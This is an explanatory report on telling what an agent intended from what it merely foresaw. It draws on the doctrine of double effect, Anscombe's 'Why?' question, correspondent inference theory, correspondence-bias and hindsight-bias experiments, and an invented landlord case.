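# Telling what an agent intended from what it merely foresaw

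## The problem and the method in outline

Every action has many effects, and the person acting usually aims at only a few of them. Courts, historians and psychologists often have to work out which ones, as does anyone wondering whether a slight was deliberate. Philosophers have long studied the distinction between what an agent intends and what the agent merely foresees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the usual starting point is Thomas Aquinas on self-defence. Aquinas argued that when one blow both saves the defender's life and kills the attacker, the defender may intend only to save his own life.

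The modern textbook illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. The terror bomber drops bombs on civilians to break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will also kill civilians nearby. Both are equally certain that civilians will die, and the same number die in each case. The example has a historical basis. In June 1940, as Di Nucci recounts in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, British orders still required crews to identify a target and aim at it. By November, the instruction to Bomber Command was simply to aim at the centre of a city, at the built-up areas rather than the dockyards or aircraft factories.

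Most philosophers who discuss the two pilots ask whether the terror bomber acts worse. That moral question rests on a factual one. If both pilots expect the same deaths, what is the difference between them, and how could anyone else detect it?

### Ends, means and side effects

An *end* is an effect the agent acts to bring about for its own sake. Both pilots can have the same end, such as victory. A *means* is an effect the agent brings about because it leads to an end, whether or not the agent likes it. The deaths and the fear they spread are means for the terror bomber, while the destruction of the factory is a means for the tactical bomber. An *intended effect* is any end or means of the action. Any other effect is a *side effect*, foreseen or not, so the deaths around the factory are a side effect of the tactical bomber's action.

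Whether an agent likes an outcome has very little to do with whether it intends that outcome. The terror bomber may hate killing people and still intend their deaths, much as a patient intends to have a painful operation. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, R. A. Duff says that such a patient wants the operation only "extrinsically", for the sake of the cure.

Conversely, an agent can want and expect an effect without intending it. Suppose the tactical bomber loathes the enemy's civilians and is pleased that some will die, but bombs the factory only for its military value. The deaths are then a *welcome by-product*, meaning a side effect the agent is glad of but did not act to obtain. Duff gives the example of a lecturer who fails Pat's essay, knowing that the grade will hurt her and wanting it to, because she has been annoying all term. But the lecturer's reason for the grade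 is that the essay deserves it. Duff admits that the lecturer might be lying about this, but the claim could be true, which is enough to make the point. Much of the difficulty in inferring aims comes from people in the lecturer's position.

### The question "why are you doing that?"

The most influential account of what makes an effect intended comes from G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She proposed that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which an answer gives the agent's reason for acting.

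The qualification matters because "why?" can be a request for other things. Speaks (2004) gives examples in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*. "Why do you think they're serving french fries?" calls for evidence, such as a sign in the cafeteria. "Why did the lights go out?" calls for a cause, such as a blown fuse. "Why did he leave the lecture?" calls for a reason, such as that he wanted more coffee, and Anscombe's question is of this kind. An agent can also reject the question by replying "I did not know I was doing that".

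If the terror bomber were asked why he is dropping bombs on that street, his answer would include "to kill the people in it", followed by "to frighten the rest". The tactical bomber's answer would not mention the deaths, except perhaps as an objection to the raid.

Anscombe's example is a man working a pump. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is pumping water, and asked why he is pumping, he says he is replenishing the house's water supply. Each answer, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes, is often a further description of the same action, and the series orders those descriptions from the movement of his arm to his final aim. If the water is poisonous and he is pumping it to kill the household, then "to poison them" is the last answer in the series. Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and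 was only doing his job. His remark gives no reason for the poisoning itself, so by her criterion he does not poison the household intentionally, though he knows he is poisoning it. She then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so.

Duff restates the idea for effects: an agent intends a result if it forms at least part of the agent's reason for acting. He applies this to the English criminal case of Mrs Hyam, who poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and set light to it to frighten her into leaving town. The fire was part of Mrs Hyam's reason for acting, but the work she made for the fire brigade was not. On Duff's analysis, neither was death or injury, although she foresaw that as likely. Duff includes the words "part of" because people often act for several reasons at once. Someone may take the train to London both to get there and because they enjoy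 trains, and would not have taken it without both reasons.

A well-known awkwardness in Anscombe's proposal is that people sometimes answer "Why?" with "no particular reason". She thought this harmless, since asking how much money is in your pocket is a reasonable question even when the answer is "none". O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, disagrees. "None" states an amount, whereas "no reason" corrects the questioner's assumption that there was a reason. A person idly drumming their fingers does it intentionally, and may find nothing appealing about it.

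O'Brien seems to have the stronger argument, and this matters in practice because an observer who assumes that every deliberate act has a further aim will always find one, even when there is none. Duff describes a more common version of this mistake. Asked why you took this route home, you say "no reason", meaning that another route would have done just as well. Your aim was to get home, but nothing particular to this route was part of that aim, so an observer would learn nothing about it by studying the shops along the way.

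### Bentham's and Sidgwick's wider usage

Some writers have used the word "intended" more broadly. Jeremy Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, called a consequence *directly* intentional when the prospect of producing it was part of what caused the person to act. He called it *obliquely* intentional when the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect of producing it was not part of what caused them to act. He divided directly intentional consequences into ultimate and mediate ones, that is, ends and means.

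Bentham illustrated these distinctions with the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. If the king's death never crossed Tyrrel's mind, it was unintentional. If Tyrrel was shooting at a stag and saw that he was as likely to hit the king, but shot anyway, the death was obliquely intentional. If he killed the king out of pure hatred, it was ultimately intentional, and if he killed him to rob the body, it was mediately intentional. Bentham also called an incident "concurrently" intentional with another when the prospects of both motivated the agent at the same time.

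Bentham kept separate names for the cases of the stag hunter and the robber. But in *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick (1874) preferred to drop the distinction in exact moral or legal discussion and to count as intended every consequence that the agent foresaw as certain or probable. He conceded that in ordinary talk of intention we usually mean the consequences the agent desired. He argued for the wider usage on the grounds that nobody can escape responsibility for a foreseen bad consequence by pleading that they did not desire it.

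Anscombe repeatedly attacked Sidgwick's move of counting foreseen consequences as intended. In *War and Murder* (1961), she gave the example of someone who goes to prison rather than perform some action, knowing that they will lose their job as a result. No reasonable person, she argued, would call the loss of the job intentional. She also complained, in a passage that *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* quotes, that Sidgwick had made this move "on behalf of everybody and just on its own account".

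We can accept Sidgwick's premise without adopting his vocabulary. The tactical bomber is answerable for deaths he knew he would cause, and he needs a very good excuse for them. But his aim was to destroy the factory, and we need a word for that. In Sidgwick's sense, both pilots intend the deaths, so we would need another term to say what each was trying to do. This report therefore uses "intended" narrowly, to cover an agent's ends and means but not foreseen side effects, however certain they were. This definition implies nothing about blame.

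The adverb "intentionally" is best avoided. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose version of the two pilots case Di Nucci quotes, thinks the pilot who bombs the factory does not intend to kill the children in the school next door, but Bratman does not deny that the pilot kills them intentionally. People also apply the word more readily to results they disapprove of, according to research by Joshua Knobe described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

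### What an intention is and how an observer finds it

Anscombe asked what it is for an effect to be intended. Finding out from the outside whether an effect was intended is a different problem, since the agent may refuse to answer or lie. We learn about intentions by watching what people do, but this does not show that intentions consist in what they do. Anscombe held that what a man actually does is the first thing to consider in an enquiry into intention, and Speaks warns against one reading of this by comparing intentions to electrons. Physicists learn about electrons from the blips on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on blips for their existence.

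The effects of an action give an observer evidence about the agent's reasons. That evidence is sometimes very good, but an effect can look exactly like an aim without being one.

Duff argues that a moment of decision need not come just before an intentional act, so we can't rely on one as a more direct sign of intention. If an old man drops his shopping, you may pick it up for him intentionally without being aware of any deliberation. Even when someone does have thoughts beforehand, nothing in the thoughts themselves marks one as the decision and another as idle speculation. The agent's own account is useful, but people deceive themselves as well as others about why they act.

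Di Nucci constructs a hard case in which both pilots want the same thing and hold the same beliefs about how to get it. Both believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy and that destroying the munitions would too, and both know that they cannot do one without the other. Di Nucci doubts that their intentions can still differ. Perhaps they can, if one pilot has built his plan around the school and the other around the plant. But an observer who had only a list of effects could not tell their intentions apart.

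Bratman's own pilots are an easier case because they may face different options. The terror bomber, for example, may have no munitions plant to attack. Bratman adds that the other pilot might well have bombed a school too if that had been the only way open to him. We can therefore know what someone intended on one occasion without knowing what they would be willing to do on another.

### The elimination method

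One natural way to look for an agent's aims is to write down everything the action could have been for and cross things off. People do this informally whenever they ask who stood to gain. Set out in order, the *elimination method* goes like this:

1. List the agent's options and the effects of each. An *option* is anything the agent could have done, including what it did and doing nothing. The alternatives matter because an effect that would have followed whatever the agent did cannot explain the choice, a thought that the social psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis turned into a theory in the 1960s.
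2. Keep the effects the agent foresaw. *Foreseen* effects are those the agent actually expected, and *foreseeable* ones are those it could have expected. An outsider can often establish only that an effect was foreseeable, and then has to argue from there.
3. Discard the effects the agent could not have wanted. "Wanted" has to include wanting something purely as a means. Otherwise the terror bomber who hates killing would get the deaths struck off his list.
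4. Test whatever is left.

Without the last step, the method would wrongly conclude that Duff's lecturer intended Pat's distress. The distress passes the first three steps because it was an effect of the grade and the lecturer both foresaw and wanted it, but the lecturer was not aiming at it. Effects that pass these steps are therefore only candidates for what the agent intended. To narrow them down, an observer has to ask something like whether the agent would still have acted if the effect had been absent (the *removal test*), or whether another option would have been just as good for the agent if the effect were certain to follow from it too (the *guarantee test*).

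Elimination also has a general weakness, because it can only identify an aim that is on the list. If the real aim was never listed, a wrong one will remain.

### The landlord's boiler

An invented case illustrates the steps. A landlord owns a block of flats with an old boiler. He could replace it in June, but he does it in January. The flats have no heating for three weeks. Two tenants who were paying low rents move out, and he relets their flats for more. The old boiler can no longer break down in midwinter. He collects a £1,000 grant before it expires. The labour costs him £3,000 more than it would have in June.

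A suspicious neighbour thinks he wanted the tenants out. The landlord's friends think he was afraid of a breakdown. Both accounts fit everything that happened, and they differ only in the role they give to each effect:

| Effect of choosing January | If he wanted the tenants out | If he feared a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks without heating | Means | Side effect |
| Two tenants on low rents leave | Means | Side effect, perhaps a welcome by-product |
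| He relets their flats for more | End | Side effect, perhaps a welcome by-product |
| No more risk of a midwinter breakdown | Side effect, probably a welcome by-product | End |
| £1,000 grant | Side effect, probably a welcome by-product | Side effect, probably a welcome by-product |
| £3,000 of extra labour costs | Unwelcome side effect | Unwelcome side effect |

(He presumably wants the higher rent for the sake of something else, and a working boiler too, but nothing turns on following the chain that far.)

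The grant covers only a third of the extra labour costs. On those two items January leaves him £2,000 worse off than June, so if he worked this out, at least one other item on the list made January worth the extra money. He might have had both the rents and the boiler in mind. In that case his aims were concurrent in Bentham's sense, and the neighbour and the friends are each half right. Or he might have worried only about the boiler, and been pleased when the two flats came free in February.

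## Listing the agent's options and their effects

The elimination method starts with a list of the agent's options and their effects. The best-known theory of how to use such a list is correspondent inference theory, from social psychology, which Jones and Davis set out in *From Acts to Dispositions* (1965). They wanted to explain how ordinary people infer what someone was trying to achieve from what that person did, and then infer what sort of person it is. The theory describes how people reason, but it also works fairly well as advice for inferring an aim from an act.

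### Correspondent inference theory

Before inferring anything, the observer must assume that the agent was able to produce the effects and knew about them beforehand. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* treats both as preconditions and notes that observers explain an act by the circumstances if it looks accidental or forced.

The observer then lists the effects of the option the agent chose and of each option the agent rejected. The observer removes any effect that all the options share, since it cannot explain the choice. The effects that remain under the chosen option are its *noncommon effects*, which the rejected options would not have had. The fewer there are, the more confident the observer can be about what the agent intended. Fiske (2010) explains that a single unique consequence is good evidence of intent, whereas with several, the agent might have intended any of them.

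Suppose a woman has two job offers in the same town at the same salary. If the only difference is that an old friend works at one of the firms, and she chooses that firm, the friend is probably the reason. If that firm also has a better pension, a shorter working week and a famous director, we can infer much less about her reason from her choice.

Jones and Davis also assumed that people generally want desirable effects, so an undesirable effect reveals more about the person who chose it. The political scientist Max Abrahms later applied the theory to how governments interpret terrorists' aims.

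Because the theory is ultimately about character, it sometimes treats an act as uninformative even when the aim is clear. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) gives the example of a man who votes for prohibition when everyone favours it. His vote does not distinguish him from his neighbours, so we learn nothing about him in particular. But an observer who only wants to know his aim can still see that he voted to get alcohol banned.

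Counting effects is also imprecise, because the number depends on how finely we divide them. The landlord's two tenants leave, and he relets their flats for more. That could count as one effect or two, and if he planned it, both are part of a single plan. So we shouldn't read much into the difference between three noncommon effects and four.

A more serious problem is that striking out the common effects can strike out the aim. In Duff's example, a person took one route home for no particular reason. Every route led home, so getting home was a common effect, but it was also the purpose of the walk. People usually consider only options that would give them what they want, so the thing they most want is often common to all of them. The list of options should therefore include doing nothing. The walker would not have got home by staying put, so with that option on the list, getting home is no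 longer a common effect and is not struck out.

### The landlord's alternatives

Which effects are noncommon depends on what we compare the action with. Besides waiting until June, the landlord could have kept the old boiler. Suppose he could also have had the work done one flat at a time, with the old boiler running until every flat was connected to the new one. Each flat would then have been cold for only a day or two. Suppose too that the two tenants would have put up with that.

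| Effect of what he did | Compared with June | Compared with no replacement | Compared with working flat by flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable boiler in later winters | Struck out | Stays | Struck out |
| No breakdown for the rest of this winter | Stays | Stays | Struck out |
| £1,000 grant | Stays | Stays | Struck out |
| Three weeks in cold flats | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Two tenants leave and he relets for more | Stays | Stays | Stays |

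When the comparison is with June, the candidates are the effects the neighbour and the friends were already arguing about, plus the grant. The wording matters, because the flats would have had no heating for three weeks in June as well. An observer who writes down "no heating" will therefore strike it out, and may miss that the tenants would not have been cold in June.

If the alternative is not replacing the boiler at all, the list of effects also includes the landlord getting a boiler that should last for years. Landlords ordinarily want that, so the neighbour's suspicion begins to look far-fetched.

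If the alternative was working flat by flat, the friends' best explanation fails, because he would have avoided a midwinter breakdown and received the grant either way. The remaining differences are the cold, the departures, the higher rents, and whatever he saved by having the fitters do the whole block at once.

These comparisons answer different questions, so none of them is the correct one. The first is about why he acted in January, the second about why he replaced the boiler at all, and the third about why he did it in the way most unpleasant for his tenants. His friends may well be right that the boiler was old, but that explains only why he replaced it. He may also have had a different reason for each choice: an old boiler, a worrying weather forecast and a discount from the fitters.

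The tenants' departure stays on the list after all three comparisons, which suggests he intended it. But the cold stays on the list too, and nobody thinks he wanted cold flats for their own sake. The comparisons can't separate an aim from a by-product of the way he did the job, because both stay on the list every time.

The landlord's decision not to have the fitters work flat by flat is evidence about his aims only if he knew he had that option, for example because they quoted him a price for it and he turned it down. An observer who picks the comparison after seeing who gained can usually get the answer he was hoping for, and the neighbour and the friends will each prefer a different comparison. It is safer to list the options first, using price quotations, letters and any other evidence of what the agent knew about at the time.

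### Expected effects and failed attempts

The rejected options have no actual effects, because nobody took them. Everything we write under "June" is a guess about what would have happened or, better, about what the landlord thought would happen. The entries under "January" should be the same kind of guess.

Suppose the two tenants had bought electric heaters and stayed. A list of actual results would not include their leaving, so the method could not identify it as his aim, even if it was the only reason he chose January. The list could also include results that nobody would think he was after, such as the fitters finding a Roman coin under the old boiler.

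An effect can belong on the list even if it is unlikely or has no real chance of happening, because the agent may still intend it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) reviews the legal definitions and uses Alexander and Kessler's example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he knows he will probably miss, but hits and kills his victim. He intended the killing even though it was unlikely. If criminal law required a likely result, a poor chance of success would be a defence. In English law, people can even intend something impossible if they think it is possible, and since the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 they can be guilty of attempting it.

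People find it hard to leave results out of their judgements. Baron and Hershey (1988) had subjects evaluate decisions about monetary gambles. The subjects rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the rejected option turned out badly than when it turned out well, although the decision-maker could not have known how it would turn out. Those the experimenters asked thought they should ignore outcomes, but they used them anyway. The study measured ratings of how well someone had thought, but outcomes probably also affect judgements of what someone was aiming at.

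Yet people are good at seeing what a failed attempt was for, even from a young age. *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, a 1995 paper by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, describes an experiment in which 18-month-old infants watched an adult try to do something with a toy and fail every time. For instance, the adult pulled at the two ends of a small dumbbell as if to separate them, but a hand kept slipping off. When these infants were given the dumbbell, they tended to pull it apart, about as often as infants who had watched an adult succeed and much more often than infants who had seen no attempt.

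Infants who see an adult try and fail to pull a dumbbell apart may learn from the tugging that it comes apart, without recognizing what the adult wanted. To test this, Meltzoff had a mechanical device make the same pulling and slipping movements. Infants who watched the device were much less likely to pull the dumbbell apart than infants who watched the adult. This doesn't establish that the infants had a concept of intention, but they had evidently picked up something from the adult's failure beyond the movements and their results.

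The list should include what the agent tried to do as well as what resulted. If the landlord's tenants had stayed, and he had then claimed that the windows urgently needed replacing in February, his attempts would suggest that he wanted the tenants to leave, even though they hadn't.

### When the agent had no real alternative

If an agent had only one option, there is nothing to compare it with, so the method should give no verdict. Observers tend to reach one anyway. The evidence is an experiment that Jones and Harris designed to test correspondent inference theory.

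Fifty-one students at Duke University read a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by a student at another university. In some booklets the exam question required the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, in some to criticise it, and in others the writer could choose. When the question required a side, the essay always took it. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude by predicting his answers to ten statements, which gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The readers' own attitudes averaged 32 on the same scale.

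In a second experiment, with 97 students, the essay became the opening speech for a college debate, and the team's adviser either assigned a side or let the debater choose. These are the average estimates from both experiments:

| | Pro-Castro text | Anti-Castro text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam, side assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate, speaker chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
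| Debate, side assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

The readers did take the assignment into account, since it halved the difference in both experiments. But if an assigned essay is no evidence of what its writer thinks, the difference should have been close to zero. The readers also understood the set-up. In the second experiment, those who read the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

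Jones and Harris wondered whether the essays were so fluent that readers thought only a sympathiser could have come up with the arguments. Their third experiment instead used recorded speeches about racial segregation and let listeners hear that the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments, but the effect persisted. In *The rocky road from acts to dispositions*, Jones (1979) accepted that critics could call the early experiments artificial, but found that the effect held up despite this criticism.

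*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes the tendency to infer a person's lasting traits or attitudes from behaviour that the situation fully explains. The experiments concern attitudes rather than aims, so they bear on our problem only indirectly. The student with the assigned essay certainly aimed to pass the exam. The equivalent mistake about aims would be to think that he wrote in order to praise Castro.

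Gilbert and Malone also distinguish two ways a situation can constrain someone. A behavioural constraint removes an option, as when a quiz contestant cannot give an answer because he does not know it, so we should delete that option from the list. A psychological constraint leaves the options in place but changes their effects. The debater could still have attacked Castro, but he would have angered his coach, so we should keep that option and add the coach's anger to its effects. "He had no choice" usually refers to a psychological constraint, which means we can still compare the person's options.

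A psychological constraint depends on how the agent sees the situation. Gilbert and Malone imagine a senator who gives a pro-choice speech to a women's organisation. She may only be trying to please her audience. But if she wrongly believes she is addressing Catholic priests, that explanation fails, and she probably means what she says.

### Why observers make the mistake

Gilbert and Malone argue that psychologists had failed to agree on a cause because there are four.

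The simplest is that observers don't know about the constraint. Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz ran a mock quiz show in which they randomly assigned some people to be quizmasters, who wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge. The contestants did badly, and observers concluded that the quizmasters were cleverer.

Observers may also know about a constraint but underestimate its strength. Sherman asked students whether they would agree to write an essay against their own views if an experimenter requested it. Nearly three quarters predicted that they would refuse, whereas most people in such experiments comply. An observer who expects people to refuse will treat compliance as stronger evidence of the writer's views than it is.

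The third cause is odder, because it comes from knowing about the situation. Snyder and Frankel showed subjects a silent film of a woman in an interview. Subjects who were told only afterwards that the topic was sex made allowances, and judged her a less anxious person than those told it was politics. Subjects who knew beforehand that the topic was sex judged her a more anxious person, because they expected her to look nervous and so saw more nervousness than the topic seemed to excuse.

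Observers may form an impression of a person quickly and correct it for the situation slowly, if at all. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull showed people a silent video of a nervous-looking woman, with subtitles giving the topics of her conversation. Some viewers had to memorise words while watching. These viewers failed to allow for the embarrassing topics, even when the topics were the words they were memorising.

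It is unclear how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. Gilbert and Malone point out that social psychologists choose situations whose power people will underestimate, because those make the interesting experiments. People can also make the opposite error. Krull found that people who set out to judge a situation while busy with another task failed to allow for the character of the person in it.

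### Whether it is a mistake

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that Jones and Harris judged their readers by the wrong standard. An assigned essay would be worthless as evidence of the writer's opinion only if everyone obeyed the assignment. Some people refuse, and those who object to the assigned position are more likely to do so. So a student who complied is a little more likely than average to agree with the essay.

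In an invented example, 100 students are told to write essays defending Castro, and 20 of them support him. If all the supporters comply and 20 of the 80 opponents refuse, supporters write 20 of the 80 essays. A reader who sees one of these essays should put the chance that its author supports Castro at 25%, up from 20%. If nobody refuses, the chance stays at 20%.

Walker and colleagues replace the two camps with a continuous scale. Let *a* be the probability that someone performs the action, *d* the strength of their disposition towards it, and *s* the pressure of the situation. Then

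log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

so a push from the situation and an inclination in the person simply add up. An observer who knows *s* and sees the action can work back to *d* with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For the assigned essays they set *s* at 2, which means that a perfectly neutral student would comply about 88% of the time. The model then gives the pattern that Jones and Harris found, with a weaker inference from assigned essays than from chosen ones, but not a zero inference. To make the inference nearly vanish, they had to raise compliance above 98%.

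Walker and colleagues are surely right that zero was the wrong standard. It is harder to say whether the readers' actual estimates were reasonable, and they did not try to fit the exact numbers. Their model also assumes that opinions about Castro vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Under that assumption, a student one standard deviation to the anti-Castro side would refuse to write the pro-Castro essay about six times in ten, which seems far too often for an exam question.

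Walker and colleagues describe an earlier study by Morris and Larrick that gives better support. Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro experiment and also asked participants how likely various people would be to write such an essay. On average, participants expected 85% of people to comply with an instruction, and their inferences about the writer were consistent with their own estimates. The 85% figure does not look like an underestimate of the pressure, because about 67% of the students complied in Sherman's study, where the essay defended an unpopular university policy.

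The remaining viewers memorised the topics and then ignored them. Having to learn a list of words is no reason to judge a conversation more or less embarrassing, so their judgements were probably worse than those of the viewers who had nothing else to do. Walker and colleagues set such experiments aside. Most likely, some inference from constrained behaviour is reasonable, but busy or hurried observers infer too much.

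### Reducing the error

Putting observers in the agent's position did not help. In their second experiment, Jones and Harris had some of the readers write an assigned essay themselves before judging someone else's, and those readers' estimates were no better.

Presenting the constraint more clearly has worked better. *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, 2018) describes a questionnaire they built to measure how strongly a person tends to neglect outside pressures. High scorers were more likely to blame people for accidents and to believe coerced confessions. Making the information about the situation easier to process improved the judgements of those most prone to the bias.

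A written list of options is one way to do that, provided the observer takes time over it and records each constraint next to the option it affects. Unlike the date of a boiler replacement, a nervous manner is ambiguous, and Snyder and Frankel's film is a reason to be careful with such evidence. It is better to first write down what the person did and then find out what they had to be nervous about.

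Suppose an inspector had condemned the landlord's boiler in early January and ordered him to replace it within the month. He could still have paid a fine and waited until June, so June stays on the list of options, with the fine as one of its effects. It would help to know what other landlords did when they received the same order. If nearly all of them replaced their boilers in January, we learn almost nothing about his aims from the month he chose. We could still ask why he didn't have the work done flat by flat.

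## Establishing what the agent foresaw

The landlord can't have chosen January to get rid of his tenants if it never occurred to him that they might leave. An outsider usually knows only that the departures were predictable. Most people would expect at least one tenant to move out after three weeks of cold. But perhaps the fitters had promised the landlord that the job would take three days, or perhaps he booked them in a rush without thinking about the tenants.

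### Degrees of foresight

Criminal lawyers have names for the main possibilities. If the landlord should have realised that tenants might leave but didn't, he was negligent. If he saw the risk and unreasonably went ahead, he was reckless. If he was practically certain that they would leave, he acted "knowingly" under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted. The Code's most serious category, "purposely", covers results that were the person's conscious object. Ashton arranges such categories in a hierarchy of increasing blame.

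This is a reasonable scale of blame but a poor guide to aims. The long-range assassin aimed to kill but expected to miss, while the tactical bomber was certain of deaths he wasn't aiming at. For the elimination method, the important distinction is between effects the agent thought of and those it didn't.

People who say "he must have known" often confuse what someone foresaw with what he should have foreseen. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient with a heart condition, who dies after taking it. The doctor had been sent literature that warned about this, but he was too lazy to read it and honestly believed the drug was safe. They argue that how much we blame him should depend on the probability of harm he would have assigned if he had read the literature.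 But he can't have prescribed the drug in order to cause a death he didn't expect.

Now suppose the patient had left the doctor some money. The death was foreseeable and the doctor gained from it, so an observer who assumes that foreseeable effects were foreseen will suspect murder. Careless people cause a lot of harm that they could have foreseen but didn't, and an observer who makes this assumption will mistake them for schemers.

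The reverse mistake is to leave out what only the agent knew. If one tenant had told the landlord in confidence that she would move in with her sister the next time the heating failed, he could foresee her departure when nobody else could.

### Louis and his uncle

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss a case they credit to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis wants to kill his uncle and sets off for his uncle's house to do it. Thinking about the plan agitates him so much that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over that pedestrian, because he had no idea who it was. But an observer who knew only that Louis wanted his uncle dead, had a plan to kill him, and caused his death would wrongly conclude that he had done it on purpose.

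Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner capture this with a definition. An agent who does *a* intended to do it only if, by the agent's own estimate, *a* was at least as good as every alternative *a*′:

Σ Pr(*s*) × [*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*a*′, *s*)] ≥ 0

Here *s* stands for a possible state of the world, Pr(*s*) is the probability the agent gives it, and *u* measures how much the agent would like the result. Suppose Louis values his uncle's death at 100, killing a stranger at −50 and hitting nobody at 0. If he thinks there is one chance in a million that the pedestrian is his uncle, hitting the pedestrian is worth almost exactly −50 to him, so he would much rather miss. If he were certain the pedestrian was his uncle, hitting him would be worth 100. Only Louis's beliefs differ between the two calculations.

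Louis's beliefs alone don't determine whether he intended the death. Suppose he had recognised his uncle through the windscreen as the car began to slide. He would have foreseen the death and been delighted, but he wouldn't have been trying to kill his uncle, because he had no control of the car. The definition gives the right answer here only because it also requires the agent to have had more than one possible action.

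Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply that requirement to a climber imagined by the philosopher Donald Davidson. The climber is holding a companion on a rope, and the thought that he could save himself by letting go upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. They argue that he had no alternative at that moment. So we have to check whether the agent had a choice, as well as what the agent believed.

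### Knowing how things turned out

An observer judging what the landlord expected already knows that two tenants left. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on the effect of such knowledge. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), he gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the description. Others also read a sentence reporting one of four possible outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

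Among the English-speaking students, those who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. The corresponding figures for a Gurkha victory were 21% and 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, and reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

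The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator reading the landlord's letters could be misled in the same way, because a tenant's passing complaint about the cold looks like a warning once the tenant has gone.

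Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. This hardly helped, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too likely. The third experiment is the closest to our problem. In it, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome. Students who knew an outcome credited the others with 8.7 points more foresight of it than students who didn't.

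Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was by Chen and colleagues (2021), who tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and when they pooled all their comparisons the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) also looked at depressive symptoms and reports the result in nearly the same words, so the two failures may not be independent.

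Chen and Seda both repeated the experiment about people's own foresight, so neither tested whether people overestimate what others foresaw. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary widely and the original figures may be too high.

### A flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the same idea on a legal decision. 76 Stanford students listened to half an hour of recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay someone $100,000 a year to watch the bridge through the winter. If ice or debris lodged under the bridge and the river flooded, the damage would be about $1,000,000. The precaution was worth its cost only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

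Some students heard the evidence as a planning meeting and had to decide whether to hire the operator. Only 6 of 25 said yes. Others heard it as a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 15 of 26 held the city liable. A third group also heard it as a trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. The instructions made no difference, and 14 of 25 held the city liable.

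The trial format may explain part of the gap, since people at a trial expect to blame someone. The study also measured what the students thought the city should have expected, rather than what it did expect. But that makes the result more worrying for anyone inferring aims, because hindsight makes more effects look foreseeable, and an observer who then assumes the agent foresaw them all makes a second error.

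An outcome can be evidence of how likely it was beforehand, and *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have neglected this evidence. Fischhoff similarly concedes that someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two wars out of four, and then learns that they won a fifth just like the others, may reasonably raise his estimate of their chances. But better evidence about the odds doesn't show what the agent believed they were, since the British commander didn't know the result of the fifth war when he set out.

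According to Kamin and Rachlinski, the methods that have reduced the bias require people to state reasons why something else might have happened, rather than only telling them to imagine it. In the landlord's case, it is easy to find reasons why the two tenants might have stayed. Moving in January is unpleasant and expensive, the flats were about to get a better boiler, and the tenants were paying low rents that they might not find elsewhere. Anyone who writes these reasons down will be less sure that the landlord foresaw that they would leave.

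### Seeing accidents as deliberate

People may also be too ready to see a choice where there was none. In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) gave participants sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which can describe either an accident or a deliberate act, and asked which it was. Participants who had to answer quickly said "deliberate" significantly more often than those who had more time. Other participants, describing the same actions in their own words, tended to present them as deliberate, even when the action was usually accidental, such as breaking a vase.

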